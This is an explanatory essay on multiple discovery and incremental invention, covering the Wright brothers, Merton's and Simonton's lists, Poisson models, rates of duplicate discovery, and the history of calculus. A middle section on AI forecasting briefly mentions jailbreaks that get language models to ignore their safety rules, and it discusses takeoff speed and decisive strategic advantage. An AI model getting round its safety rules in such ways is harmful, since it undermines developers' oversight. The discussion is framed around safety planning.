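# Multiple discovery and gradual accumulation behind apparently sudden inventions, and what they imply for AI progress

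## What it means for an invention to be sudden or gradual

A multiple discovery, or "multiple", is a discovery or invention that two or more people or groups make independently at about the same time. Scholars who study multiples usually also observe that inventions depend on accumulated ideas, parts, data and failed attempts. Both observations are evidence against the view that invention is a sudden act by one person. People also cite them in the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), where forecasters disagree over whether future systems will improve in leaps or in steps small enough to follow.

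The first aeroplane flight can be seen as either sudden or gradual. On 17 December 1903, Orville and Wilbur Wright, brothers who ran a bicycle shop in Ohio, flew a machine from the sands near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. No one had flown a self-propelled, heavier-than-air craft before.

In 1899, the Wright brothers wrote to the Smithsonian Institution for everything it had on flight. By then, as Lemley recounts in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), George Cayley had described the basic layout of wing, fuselage and tail, Alphonse Pénaud had designed a tail that kept a craft stable, and Otto Lilienthal had flown a series of gliders. The Wrights adopted nearly all of this and added a means of control, a single cable that warped the wing and turned the rudder at the same time.

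Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, disputes in his article the story of the lone inventor, in which a gifted individual solves a problem that has stumped the experts. He argues that American patent law assumes this story. The law refuses a patent on anything obvious to an ordinary practitioner, and it offers a monopoly to encourage inventions that nobody else would have made.

The opposing view is that inventions arrive when their ingredients are ready, and that if one inventor had not done the work, another soon would have. Lemley gives several reasons to expect this. A new demand sets many people to work on the same thing at once. A component may suddenly improve. If batteries became much cheaper and longer-lasting, for example, many designers would build portable versions of devices that had needed a wall socket. Physics permits only certain solutions, and inventors who read the same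 literature know the same physics. Finally, a step in a long process tends to come after the steps before it, whoever takes it, whereas a flash of genius could come in any decade.

### Several inventors, long preparation, smooth performance

People who hold the ingredients view often treat three claims as one: that several people reached the invention independently, that long preparation came before it, and that performance rose smoothly, so the new device did only a little better than the best device already in use.

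A hypothetical example shows that each can be true without the other. Suppose the best water filter in a country cleans 600 litres an hour, and that record has risen by two litres a year.

An invention can have several independent inventors without long preparation or gradual improvement. For example, a ship could bring in a mineral that nobody there has seen before, and within a month two potters in distant towns, who have never heard of each other, could pack it into a filter on a whim and clean 800 litres of water an hour.

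In another version of this example, there is no ship and there are no potters. One engineer works for forty years on a problem that interests nobody else, using the published failures of people long dead. Her first ninety-nine membranes leak, and the hundredth cleans 800 litres. The preparation is long, but she has no rival and the record still jumps.

A single potter might also discover by luck a glaze that no one had thought of trying. His first glazed filter cleans 602 litres an hour, and the next year's cleans 604. Although he had no rivals or forerunners, a plot of the filters' output would show the earlier trend continuing.

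In real history, the claims tend to be true together. Anyone can learn from published failures, so a long period of preparation makes it more likely that two people will finish at the same time. But a historian who has found a machine's forerunners still has to look for its rivals and measure how far it outdid its predecessors.

Lemley treats duplication and incremental steps as separate points, but he goes further when he writes that invention is "not a discontinuity, but an incremental step in an ongoing process". His evidence consists mainly of predecessors, rival patents and lawsuits, which can show what an inventor knew and borrowed but not how much better the new machine worked.

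A dispute over the article involved a similar confusion. In *Lemley Responds*, Lemley (2011) replied to two critics, John Howells and Ron Katznelson, and restated his thesis as the claim that the most significant inventions were often cases of sequential improvement or simultaneous invention. In *Rebuttal Finale*, Howells and Katznelson read the phrase "sequential improvement" as a sign that he had given up many of his claims of simultaneity. They agreed that invention is often sequential but thought the point too ordinary to need a long article.

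The charge of retreat is unfair, since the original article had argued for incremental steps throughout. But the critics are right that these are different claims. The "or" in Lemley's thesis makes it easy to satisfy, because an invention needs only forerunners or rivals, not both, to count in its favour. His account of the aeroplane, for example, names many people whose work the Wrights drew on, but nobody who independently made a powered flight at about the same time.

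### How to size a jump

Judging whether performance rose smoothly requires a metric, a quantity people use to measure progress, such as fuel efficiency, distance flown or a test score. A discontinuity, or jump, is an advance that takes a metric far above the level expected from its past trend.

A convenient unit for a jump is the year of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of technology trends by a research group that studies the future of AI, used this unit to express how early each advance came. The formula is:

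Size of jump in years = (new value − value expected on the past trend) ÷ yearly progress on that trend

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. Today a new device raises it to 800. The old trend would have brought it to 610, so the device is 190 units ahead, a jump equal to 95 years of progress at the old rate.

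Suppose a new water filter cleans a record 600 litres an hour. The record was 500 a decade ago and 400 a century ago, so it rose by an average of two litres an hour per year over the century but ten per year over the last decade. Suppose also that the new filter needs an expensive mineral, so it cleans no more water per penny than the old trend would predict.

| Metric | Stretch of past data | Yearly progress | Expected today | Actual today | Jump |
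|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litres per hour | 100 years | 2 | 610 | 800 | 95 years |
| Litres per hour | 10 years | 10 | 650 | 800 | 15 years |
| Litres per penny | 10 years | 1 | 65 | 65 | none |

Every row describes the same filter. Which row to use depends on what people wanted from filters and on whether the last decade was a temporary spurt or the start of a lasting trend, so we can't choose it by arithmetic.

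Real devices can be measured in even more ways. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton, AI Impacts lists the amount ginned per minute in perfect conditions, the amount per worker per day, the cost, the number of injuries and the number of gins in use, among others. AI Impacts left out quantities that nobody is trying to improve, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because these can change suddenly for reasons unrelated to technology.

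Many technologies improve by a steady percentage each year instead of a steady amount. For an exponential trend of this kind the formula works on logarithms:

Size of jump in years = (log of new value − log of expected value) ÷ yearly rise in the log

Suppose a metric stood at 50 twenty years ago, at 100 ten years ago and at 800 today. If it had been doubling every decade, it should be at 200 today. The actual value is two doublings higher, which is a jump of 20 years. But a straight line fits the two earlier points equally well. On a linear trend, the metric had been gaining five units a year and should be at 150 today. It is 650 units higher, which is a jump of 130 years.

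When the data are thin, no formula can settle what the past trend was, so researchers have to use judgement. AI Impacts leaned towards an exponential trend in doubtful cases and did not calculate the size of a jump when there were fewer than two earlier data points. Its researchers also judged by eye whether each advance broke clearly with an established trend, and called the ones that did "robust". A figure such as 95 years therefore depends partly on their judgement.

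The formula can also give a jump of zero for a change that people who lived through it would surely call sudden. If a metric stays flat for a century and then makes up all of that century's expected progress in a day, the jump is zero because the expected value kept rising the whole time.

Two other patterns are easy to mistake for a jump. The first is a change of slope, a lasting change in the rate of progress that can happen with or without a jump. If filters had gained two litres a year for a century and then began gaining twenty, no single model would need to be far better than the one before, but within a few decades the record would be far beyond what the old trend implied. A single surprising point could be either a lone jump or the start of a steeper trend, so AI Impacts waited for two fast advances in a row before measuring later ones against a new, faster trend.

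Thresholds are one way that smooth progress on one metric can produce a jump on another. A threshold is a value of some input at which the output changes in kind. For example, a plank can't serve as a bridge until it is long enough to span the stream. If the longest plank in a village gets a little longer each year, a record of its length will show steady growth, while the number of people crossing will stay at zero for years and then rise sharply.

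The first instance of an invention needs separate treatment because the formula would divide by zero. There were no powered aeroplane flights until the Wrights flew, so earlier yearly progress was zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of the Xootr, a brand of scooter. The number of Xootrs in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress in one step even though the change was unimportant.

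AI Impacts excludes such cases, reasoning that an important first should also show up in some broader metric with earlier data. For the aeroplane, one such metric is the speed at which people cross an ocean. This reasoning is sensible, but a survey of this kind will miss any effect that no one had thought to measure beforehand.

### Why forecasters of AI care

How suddenly an invention arrives affects whether people will have warning and a chance to correct their mistakes. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI, one of the leading AI developers, writes that it once expected a single, discontinuous arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

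OpenAI argues for releasing models step by step because, in what it calls a continuous world, developers learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one. In a discontinuous world, they can only practice, by treating today's systems with more caution than those systems seem to need. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of misuse.

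A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety rules. When someone finds one, the developer can fix the fault in the next version, as long as that version is not too powerful to modify safely. If it might be too powerful, the developer may have to find every such fault before release.

AI Impacts notes that a jump in progress on the way to AGI would also make it easier for one party to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. When progress is smooth, a rival six months behind has a system six months worse, but just after a jump the same rival could be decades of ordinary progress behind.

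Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Gradualism is the view that slightly weaker AI, with nearly as large effects on the world, will come before very powerful AI. Because this is a claim about smooth performance, supporting it with past inventions requires showing that the forerunners did nearly as much as the invention that followed, not just that they existed.

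Continuous change can still be uncomfortably fast. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks what a "continuous" process is meant to be and calls OpenAI's message about pace confusing. The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that the face of Mount Everest is continuous, with each point barely higher or lower than the next, but nobody would want to ski down it. The essay discusses Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them.

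*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, raises the same concern about AI that speeds up AI research. Such a feedback loop could leave very little calendar time to react. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how fast AI progresses per month or year, as well as the size of any jump.

The word "jump" can be misleading. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". By the formula, leaps of equal size at equal intervals are the trend, so each new one is a jump of zero years. Larger leaps at the same intervals could mean the slope has changed. Pachocki also fears that no one is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, which could happen without any one system being far above the trend.

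## How often discoveries are made more than once

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. Familiar examples are the calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed separately, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers on the same day. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place.

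Longer lists followed. Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, had 264 cases by 1961. The psychologist Dean Simonton collected 1,434. In *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), Li, Lin and Wu call his collection the largest to date and say it took a decade of manual searching. Merton also noticed that people kept rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery itself. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he names Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among those who had stated it.

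A list of multiples, however long, can't show how common they are, because it leaves out singletons, the discoveries that only one person or group made. Simonton's 1,434 cases would be nearly all discoveries if people had made 1,500 since the Middle Ages, but a tiny fraction if they had made ten million. Lemley goes too far when he writes that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that almost all were invented simultaneously or nearly so, because supporting "almost all" also requires a count of the exceptions. He adds that the exceptions often came from an accident or an experimental error, which is plausible.

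### Merton's view of singletons

Merton thought the lists understated how common multiple discoveries are. He argued that once a result is in print, others working on the problem drop it, so the discovery is recorded as one person's work. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his thought, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that seem to have been made only once.

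Discoveries that stayed secret are one piece of evidence. The eighteenth-century English scientist Henry Cavendish left many results unpublished, and after his death other people made the same discoveries without knowing of his. If he had published, historians would presumably count these as discoveries made only once.

Merton's other evidence is that scientists behave as if they expect someone else to make the same discovery. They hide their early work, rush into print to stake a claim and fight bitterly over who was first. When a researcher asked eminent American scientists what spurred them on, they named rivalry more often than anything except curiosity. Merton also had a rule of thumb that if a biographer says his subject cared nothing for priority, a priority dispute will probably turn up a few pages later. One book, for example, quotes Harvey Cushing's description of his fellow surgeon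 William Halsted as indifferent to priority. Some twenty pages later, it prints a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated all of another man's work on cocaine anaesthesia by five or six years. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this concern for priority among Merton's more plausible arguments.

But scientists can have good reason to worry about being beaten to a result, as Merton described, even if most projects have no successful rival. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of the respondents, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had happened to their current project. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of this research, assumes that these projects were on average halfway done, which gives a risk of about 2.5%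 per project. A scientist who does forty projects at that risk has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once, close to the 63% in Hagstrom's survey.

Merton wrote in 1963 that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified because historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed. If each team independently has a 30% chance of solving a problem within ten years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97% with ten teams and 51% with two. Merton therefore warned funding agencies against cutting "wasteful duplication" by giving one grant per problem, because the problem might then go unsolved.

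He still thought genius was real. In his view, others would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but it would have taken a good number of people to make them all.

### The Poisson model

Chance alone can produce multiples. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, imagined 1,000 blindfolded men reaching up into a tree with 1,000 apples, each grasping one at random. Some apples end up with one hand on them, some with several and some with none. The apples are possible discoveries and the hands are successful attempts to make them. Simonton developed this idea into a theory in which many people make attempts, each with a small chance of success, and occasionally two of them make the same discovery.

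The number of successes per discovery then follows a Poisson distribution:

Share of possible discoveries with n successes = μⁿ × e^(−μ) ÷ n!

Here μ is the average number of successes per possible discovery, e is about 2.718, and n! is the product of the whole numbers up to n (0! counts as 1). On Price's tree μ is one, so nobody picks e^(−1), or 37%, of the apples. One person picks each of another 37%, and several people reach each of the remaining 26%. Since only 63% of the possible discoveries get made, multiples are about 42% of the discoveries made (26.4 ÷ 63.2).

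| Average successes per possible discovery | Found by nobody | Found by one party | Found by several | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 4.6 | 1% | 5% | 94% | 95% |

More than a third of the apples on Price's tree are left unpicked, but someone who saw only the picked ones would find many multiples and might conclude that every apple was bound to be picked. Even an apple that three men reached for was no more likely to be picked than any other. If all the men reached again at random, it would have a 37% chance of being left on the tree. For any given discovery to be 99% certain, the average number of men reaching for each apple would have to be about 4.6, and 95% of the discoveries made would then be multiples.

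If each possible discovery is made an average of once per decade and people keep trying at the same rate, less than 1% of the discoveries will remain unmade after five decades. A discovery that is missed at first may therefore only be delayed, provided that people keep looking for it.

The model fits part of the evidence surprisingly well. Merton sorted his 264 cases by the number of independent discoverers, and they can be compared with what a Poisson distribution with an average of one would give for the same total:

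| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Poisson model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | fewer than 1 |

The fit is good for up to four discoverers but very poor beyond that. Li and colleagues found the same excess of cases with many discoverers (a "long tail") in Merton's list, Simonton's list and two newer datasets.

We would expect a long tail if some discoveries are easier to make than others. Suppose that half of all possible discoveries are made twice each on average, while the other half are out of reach. The overall average is still one, but 57% of possible discoveries go unmade, compared with 37% if all were equally easy, and 69% of those made are multiples, compared with 42%. So multiples can become more common while more discoveries go unmade. Data on the discoveries people made can't settle how many they missed,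 because models that fit the same spread of twins and triplets can give widely different estimates of the number that nobody finds.

Price's men also can't communicate, whereas scientists read journals. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued in 1983 that a theory of multiples has to allow for communication, since news of a first success makes a second less likely. Merton made the same point about singletons. It means that the lists contain fewer duplicates than they would if nobody published.

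### Rates among ordinary papers and patents

Measuring how often discoveries are made more than once requires a collection that also includes those made only once. The Protein Data Bank comes close to being one. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, deposit nearly every finished model there, usually in confidence until they publish, so Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could see when two teams had been working separately on the same protein or a closely related one. Clancy reports that this happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017, close to the figure he derives from Hagstrom's survey.

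Other methods give a wider range. Deryc Painter and colleagues looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine and reused in later papers. Of 3,488 such words, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year, but some of those papers shared an author, and Clancy thinks the true share is nearer 2% to 3%. Michaël Bikard searched PubMed, a database of 29.3 million medical and biological papers, for pairs that later authors habitually cite together in the same brackets. He found only 10,927 pairs, but his method can detect only papers with several citations, so this number is hard to convert into a rate.

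Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013, American law awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply, and the Patent Office held "interference" proceedings when two applicants claimed the same invention. Clancy calculates that even if all 1,329 interference decisions between 1998 and 2014 concerned true duplicates, they would equal only 0.02% of successful applications. Interferences probably miss most duplicates, since an inventor who learns of a rival's patent has little reason to apply. Clancy also counted the patents that examiners cited when blocking later applications that were then abandoned. From these he estimates that at most about 8% of patented inventions are reinvented by others within a decade.

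All these rates are far below what the famous cases suggest, and critics have long suspected that the lists of multiples are long because the discoveries on them are famous. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) is a useful check because it starts from a list of inventions rather than a list of multiples. Potter took about 190 inventions dated 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline of historic inventions and searched the history of each for other inventors.

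The share of inventions that had a rival depends on how much the rival must have done to count. For 105 of the inventions, or 55%, somebody else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. Julius Lilienfeld, for instance, filed a patent for something like the transistor in 1926, two decades before Bell Labs made one, though he probably never built it. For 72 inventions, or 38%, somebody else had succeeded or come close, as Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both did with the jet engine. The rates varied little between mechanical, chemical and electrical inventions, and he saw no clear trend over time.

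So fame matters, but it doesn't account for all the duplicates. The most likely reason for the gap between Potter's 38% and the 2% or 3% among ordinary papers is that important problems attract more people. Many inventors designed safer lamps for mines, for example, because the existing ones set off explosions that killed miners. Few people try to work out the shape of an obscure protein. Historians have also searched harder for Edison's rivals than for those of a forgotten patentee, and Potter doubts that anyone could repeat his exercise for minor inventions, because hardly anybody has written about them.

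### When the news did not travel

A discovery can be replaceable even if nobody else makes it at the same time. If Einstein had died in childhood, someone finding relativity later would have been enough to replace him. Clancy works out what the rates imply for an ordinary idea that its author drops. If somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is between 54% and 67%. He assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, but it could rise if later work makes the idea more obvious, or fall if the field moves on from the question.

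Wars give a more direct test of Merton's claim that publication cuts multiples short. If he is right, two groups of scientists who can't read each other's work should go on to make the same discoveries. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared the titles of the two sides' papers and found that their subjects grew less similar each year of the war, so the two sides were not simply duplicating each other's work.

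The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might help. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier around 1990, he learned that they had worked extensively on similar problems. Following Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold, Soviet researchers had also built up whole subfields in which Americans had done much less than the size of their profession would suggest.

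This evidence counts against the view that, for every discovery, someone else would have made it independently within a few decades. It is weaker evidence about the most important discoveries. Paper titles show what people worked on but can't show whether they missed a breakthrough, and Clancy notes that the arrival of Soviet mathematics does not seem to have transformed American mathematics.

### A search through forty million papers

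Li and colleagues tried to find multiples automatically, using more than 40 million journal articles. They used the disruption index, a measure of whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) ÷ (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. If 80 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite both and 10 cite only its references, D is 0.7. D runs from −1 to 1, and most papers are close to zero. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA has a D of 0.88.

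Li and colleagues interpret a high D score as a sign that a new paper has displaced its most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. They took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and treated those that displaced the same reference as versions of one discovery. The number of papers per displaced reference had a long tail that the Poisson model did not fit. They conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

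The argument assumes that two papers which displace the same reference have made the same discovery. In support of this, Li and colleagues report that highly disruptive papers share a field with their most-cited reference 62% of the time, against 1.5% for papers matched at random. Their example of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing also fits the assumption, since both built on Kurt Gödel's 1931 work and independently reached equivalent accounts of what can be computed.

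But there were only 292 fields, and two papers can both belong to molecular biology and have little else in common. Another of their examples is Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper, a founding work of chaos theory, whose most-cited reference was Lord Rayleigh's 1916 study of convection in a fluid heated from below. A paper that replaced Rayleigh's study with a better account of convection would count as Lorenz's twin even if it contained nothing about chaos. The rule as stated also sets no limit on the years between twins. Some older works are so widely used that many later papers will displace them for different reasons, which could produce a long tail by itself.

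Kim, Kojaku and Ahn explain in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) why the index also misses real twins. Suppose two teams publish the same breakthrough in separate papers, and 100 later papers cite both and nothing older. Each team's paper has a D of 1. If one of them also cites the other, all 100 later papers cite both that paper and one of its references, so its D falls to −1.

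In 1964, for example, Peter Higgs and, separately, François Englert and Robert Brout explained how particles could have mass. Higgs cited the other paper, which lowered his paper's D from 0.28 to −0.27. Englert and Brout's paper has a D of 0.15. Neither paper would pass a cutoff of 0.2, so the count would miss one of the best-known multiples in modern physics.

Kim and colleagues instead trained a model to place papers near each other when later research uses them in similar ways, and looked in physics journals for close pairs from the same year. They checked the 80 candidate papers with more than 300 citations and classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries, but only 34 of these were independent. In the other 30, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers. This kind of search finds candidates well, but someone still has to read them. Neither the search nor Li and colleagues'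 long tail can show that breakthroughs are inevitable, because a database of papers doesn't include discoveries that nobody made.

### The same discovery, made independently

A more basic objection is that "the same discovery" has no fixed meaning. Carl Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons both built steam turbines in the 1880s, but of different types, so their work counts as a multiple only if the two designs are treated as one invention. Almost any discovery can be made a multiple or a single by describing it more vaguely or more precisely. Potter admits that many of his classifications were judgement calls, such as how to treat Vasily Petrov, who produced an electric arc before Humphry Davy but doesn't seem to have tried to make a lamp from it.

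In 1983 the economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter standard, crediting people with a discovery only if it was the central message of their work, not a passing remark. This removes some weak cases. For the rest, how closely two discoveries must match to count as the same depends on the question. If we want to know whether the world would have had steam turbines without Parsons, de Laval's different design is relevant as long as it could have done the same jobs or led to something that did.

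It is just as hard to judge whether discoveries were independent. Thomas Hancock and Charles Goodyear both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after examining a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Li and colleagues describe Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as having proposed the double helix independently of Watson and Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen X-ray data from Franklin's laboratory. In cases like these, the second discoverer might not have succeeded without the first, so they can't show that the first was replaceable.

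Even people who never hear of each other often share teachers, books and instruments. This fits Merton's theory that a common stock of knowledge leads separate people to the same result. But it limits what we can conclude from multiple discoveries, because two chemists who read the same decisive paper are good substitutes for each other but not for its author. This objection doesn't apply to every case. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in formulas for sums of powers, appeared in a posthumous book by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and in one by Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713, and historians who have looked for a link between the two think they were independent.

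If a famous invention's creator had not produced it, someone else probably would have produced a version, often within a few years. Reinhold Rüdenberg invented the electron microscope a year after a team in Berlin did. A discovery that more than one group makes can still go far beyond what came before. On 11 November 1974, two teams of physicists, one led by Burton Richter and the other by Samuel Ting, announced the same new particle, the J/psi. If either team had missed it, physics would have lost very little time. But the particle did not fit the accepted model of three quarks, and it changed the field so abruptly that physicists still call its discovery the November Revolution.

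## Calculus before, between and after Newton and Leibniz

Calculus is the mathematics of continuous change. Its two halves are differentiation, which finds how steep a curve is at a given point, and integration, which finds the area under a curve. On a graph of a car's distance against time, the steepness of the curve is the car's speed. On a graph of its speed against time, the area under the curve is the distance covered.

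Isaac Newton developed his version of calculus in England in 1665 and 1666, and Gottfried Leibniz developed his in Paris in 1675. Their work is the standard example of multiple discovery, but they had many predecessors. Baron's *The origins of the infinitesimal calculus* (1987) devotes some 250 pages to earlier mathematicians and covers Newton and Leibniz only in an epilogue.

### Areas and tangents before Newton

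In the third century BC, Archimedes found areas and volumes by imagining a figure as a stack of slices with no thickness. He weighed these slices on an imaginary lever against those of a figure whose size he already knew. In *Der Prioritätsstreit zwischen Leibniz und Newton*, a history of the two men's quarrel, the German mathematician Sonar (2017) writes that Archimedes thought this method too absurd to publish. Archimedes instead devised a purely geometrical proof of each result and kept quiet about how he had found it.

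In the fourteenth century, mathematicians in Kerala, in south-west India, discovered infinite series, which are sums with endlessly many terms. One of them was π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …, which Leibniz rediscovered in 1673. Ornes reports in *56. Calculus Was Developed in Medieval India* that the historian George Gheverghese Joseph believes he can show how this work may have reached Europe, but the transmission remains a conjecture.

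Bonaventura Cavalieri, an Italian, turned slicing into a general method in the 1630s. He reasoned that two figures have equal areas if their slices have equal lengths at every height. Critics soon found that careless slicing led to contradictions. For example, a line from the top of a lopsided triangle straight down to its base divides it into a narrow side and a wide side. Every vertical slice on the narrow side matches one of the same height on the wide side, yet the wide side has the larger area.

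At about the same time, Pierre de Fermat in France worked out how to find a curve's highest and lowest points and its tangents, the straight lines that just touch it. In the 1650s John Wallis, at Oxford, found the areas under x², x³ and higher powers by summing series of numbers, then extended the pattern to fractional powers.

The Scottish mathematician James Gregory and Isaac Barrow, a professor at Cambridge, proved that finding tangents and finding areas are inverse problems. Mathematicians now call this the fundamental theorem of calculus. For example, the region under the line y = 2x, from zero to x, is a triangle with base x and height 2x, so its area is x². That area can be plotted as a second curve, y = x². The theorem is that the slope of the second curve always equals the height of the first, so the slope of x² must be 2x.

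Gregory published his proof of the fundamental theorem of calculus in 1668 and Barrow published his in 1670, so neither book could have helped Newton, who had the theorem by 1666. Gregory and Barrow may also have worked independently of each other. Nauenberg, in *Barrow and Leibniz on the fundamental theorem of the calculus* (2011), cites evidence that Barrow had almost finished his manuscript when Gregory's book reached him.

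### The slope of y = x², three ways

Fermat's method, in modern symbols, starts from a point x and a second point a small distance e further along. Between them the curve rises from x² to (x + e)², so:

Rise ÷ distance = ((x + e)² − x²) ÷ e = 2x + e

Fermat then dropped the e, leaving a slope of 2x. At x = 3, the slope is 6. He actually worked with the lengths of lines in a diagram, but the reasoning was much the same.

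Newton thought of x and y as quantities that flow in time. He called the quantities fluents and their speeds fluxions, which he later wrote as ẋ and ẏ. In a tiny moment o, x grows by ẋo and y grows by ẏo:

y + ẏo = (x + ẋo)² = x² + 2xẋo + ẋ²o²

Subtracting y = x² and dividing by o gives ẏ = 2xẋ + ẋ²o. Newton dropped the last term, which leaves ẏ ÷ ẋ = 2x. If x is growing by one unit a second, y is growing by six units a second when x passes 3.

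Leibniz wrote dx and dy for infinitely small differences in x and y, and had a rule for products: d(uv) = u dv + v du. The rule comes from multiplying out (u + du)(v + dv), subtracting uv and discarding du dv as negligible. Since x² is x times x:

dy = x dx + x dx = 2x dx, so dy/dx = 2x

By the autumn of 1676, according to a biography quoted by the Mathematical Association of America, Leibniz had the rule d(xⁿ) = nxⁿ⁻¹dx for whole and fractional powers. Anyone who knows this rule can differentiate such a power at once.

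All three men introduced a small change, worked out its effect and discarded what was left over. The last step seems inconsistent, because Fermat, for example, divided by e, which can't be done if e is zero, and then removed it as though it were zero. Karl Marx, who left manuscripts on the subject, wrote that Newton and Leibniz had reached true results "by a positively false mathematical procedure".

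Historians now consider Leibniz's calculus far more coherent than that, as *Marx versus Engels on infinitesimals* (2026) explains, but they still disagree about what he took infinitely small quantities to be. For instance, in *Leibniz's contested infinitesimals* (2025), Katz and Kuhlemann argue against Arthur and Rabouin's view that Leibniz considered these quantities contradictory.

Barrow had avoided the problem. Nauenberg shows that one of Barrow's two proofs of the fundamental theorem used only inequalities between finite areas, and that Bernhard Riemann used a similar bound when he defined the integral in 1854. Mathematicians did not justify all of calculus in this way until the nineteenth century, so they were still building it long after its supposed invention.

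### What Newton and Leibniz added

Fermat's method was good enough for finding the slope of x², but the new methods were better for harder curves. The Dutch mathematician Jan Hudde had a rule for finding highest and lowest points that worked only for equations without square roots or other radicals. Newton wrote in 1672 that his own method had no such limit, and Leibniz claimed the same advantage in the title of his first paper on calculus.

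Newton also had a general way to find areas. If a curve was too awkward to handle directly, he rewrote its equation as an infinite series of powers of x and found the area under each term. Nicolaus Mercator published such a series in 1668, but only for the hyperbola.

Both men also turned the link between slopes and areas into a routine method. Slopes can be found by following rules, so it is easy to list curves with their slopes. Reading the list in reverse gives areas. For example, x² has the slope 2x, so the area under 2x is x². Gregory and Barrow had proved the theorem behind this method but had not made it an everyday technique. The mathematician Otto Toeplitz thought Barrow was "in a very large measure" the theorem's real discoverer, but added that Barrow never moved from Greek-style geometry to calculation.

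Leibniz's notation made the calculation easier still. Barrow had proved, with a geometrical diagram, a theorem about a curve that starts at a height of zero. Multiply the curve's height y by its slope at every point, and plot the result as a new curve. The area under the new curve is half the square of y. In 1686 Leibniz derived this in what amounts to one line:

∫ y (dy/dx) dx = ∫ y dy = ½y²

The sign ∫, a stretched S for "sum", stands for integration. The two dx's cancel as they would in an ordinary fraction, so a reader can follow the proof without a diagram. The sign first appeared in print in the same paper, as Swetz notes in *Mathematical Treasure*. *Learning and Teaching Calculus Through Its History* (2026) credits the notation's brevity and flexibility with helping mathematicians apply calculus to new problems in mechanics and probability.

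### The documents and the quarrel

Newton wrote up his discoveries in October 1666 but did not publish them. When he saw that Mercator's book contained one of his own results, he responded with a second manuscript, *De analysi*. Barrow sent it to John Collins, who handled mathematical correspondence for the Royal Society. Collins made copies and wanted to print it, but Newton refused.

Leibniz introduced the signs d and ∫ in four manuscripts that he dated between 25 October and 11 November 1675. Knobloch (2016), in *Originalität, Priorität und Reputation*, sets out how long each man's work then waited for a printer:

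| Work | Written | First printed |
|---|---|---|
| Newton, *De analysi* | 1669 | 1711 |
| Newton, *Method of Fluxions* | 1670–71 | 1736 |
| Newton, *On the Quadrature of Curves* | by 1693 | 1704 |
| Leibniz, differential calculus | 1675 | 1684 |
| Leibniz, integral calculus | 1675 | 1686 |
| Leibniz, treatise on the foundations | 1676 | 1993 (in full) |

Newton therefore made the discovery about nine years earlier, and Leibniz published a full account about twenty years earlier.

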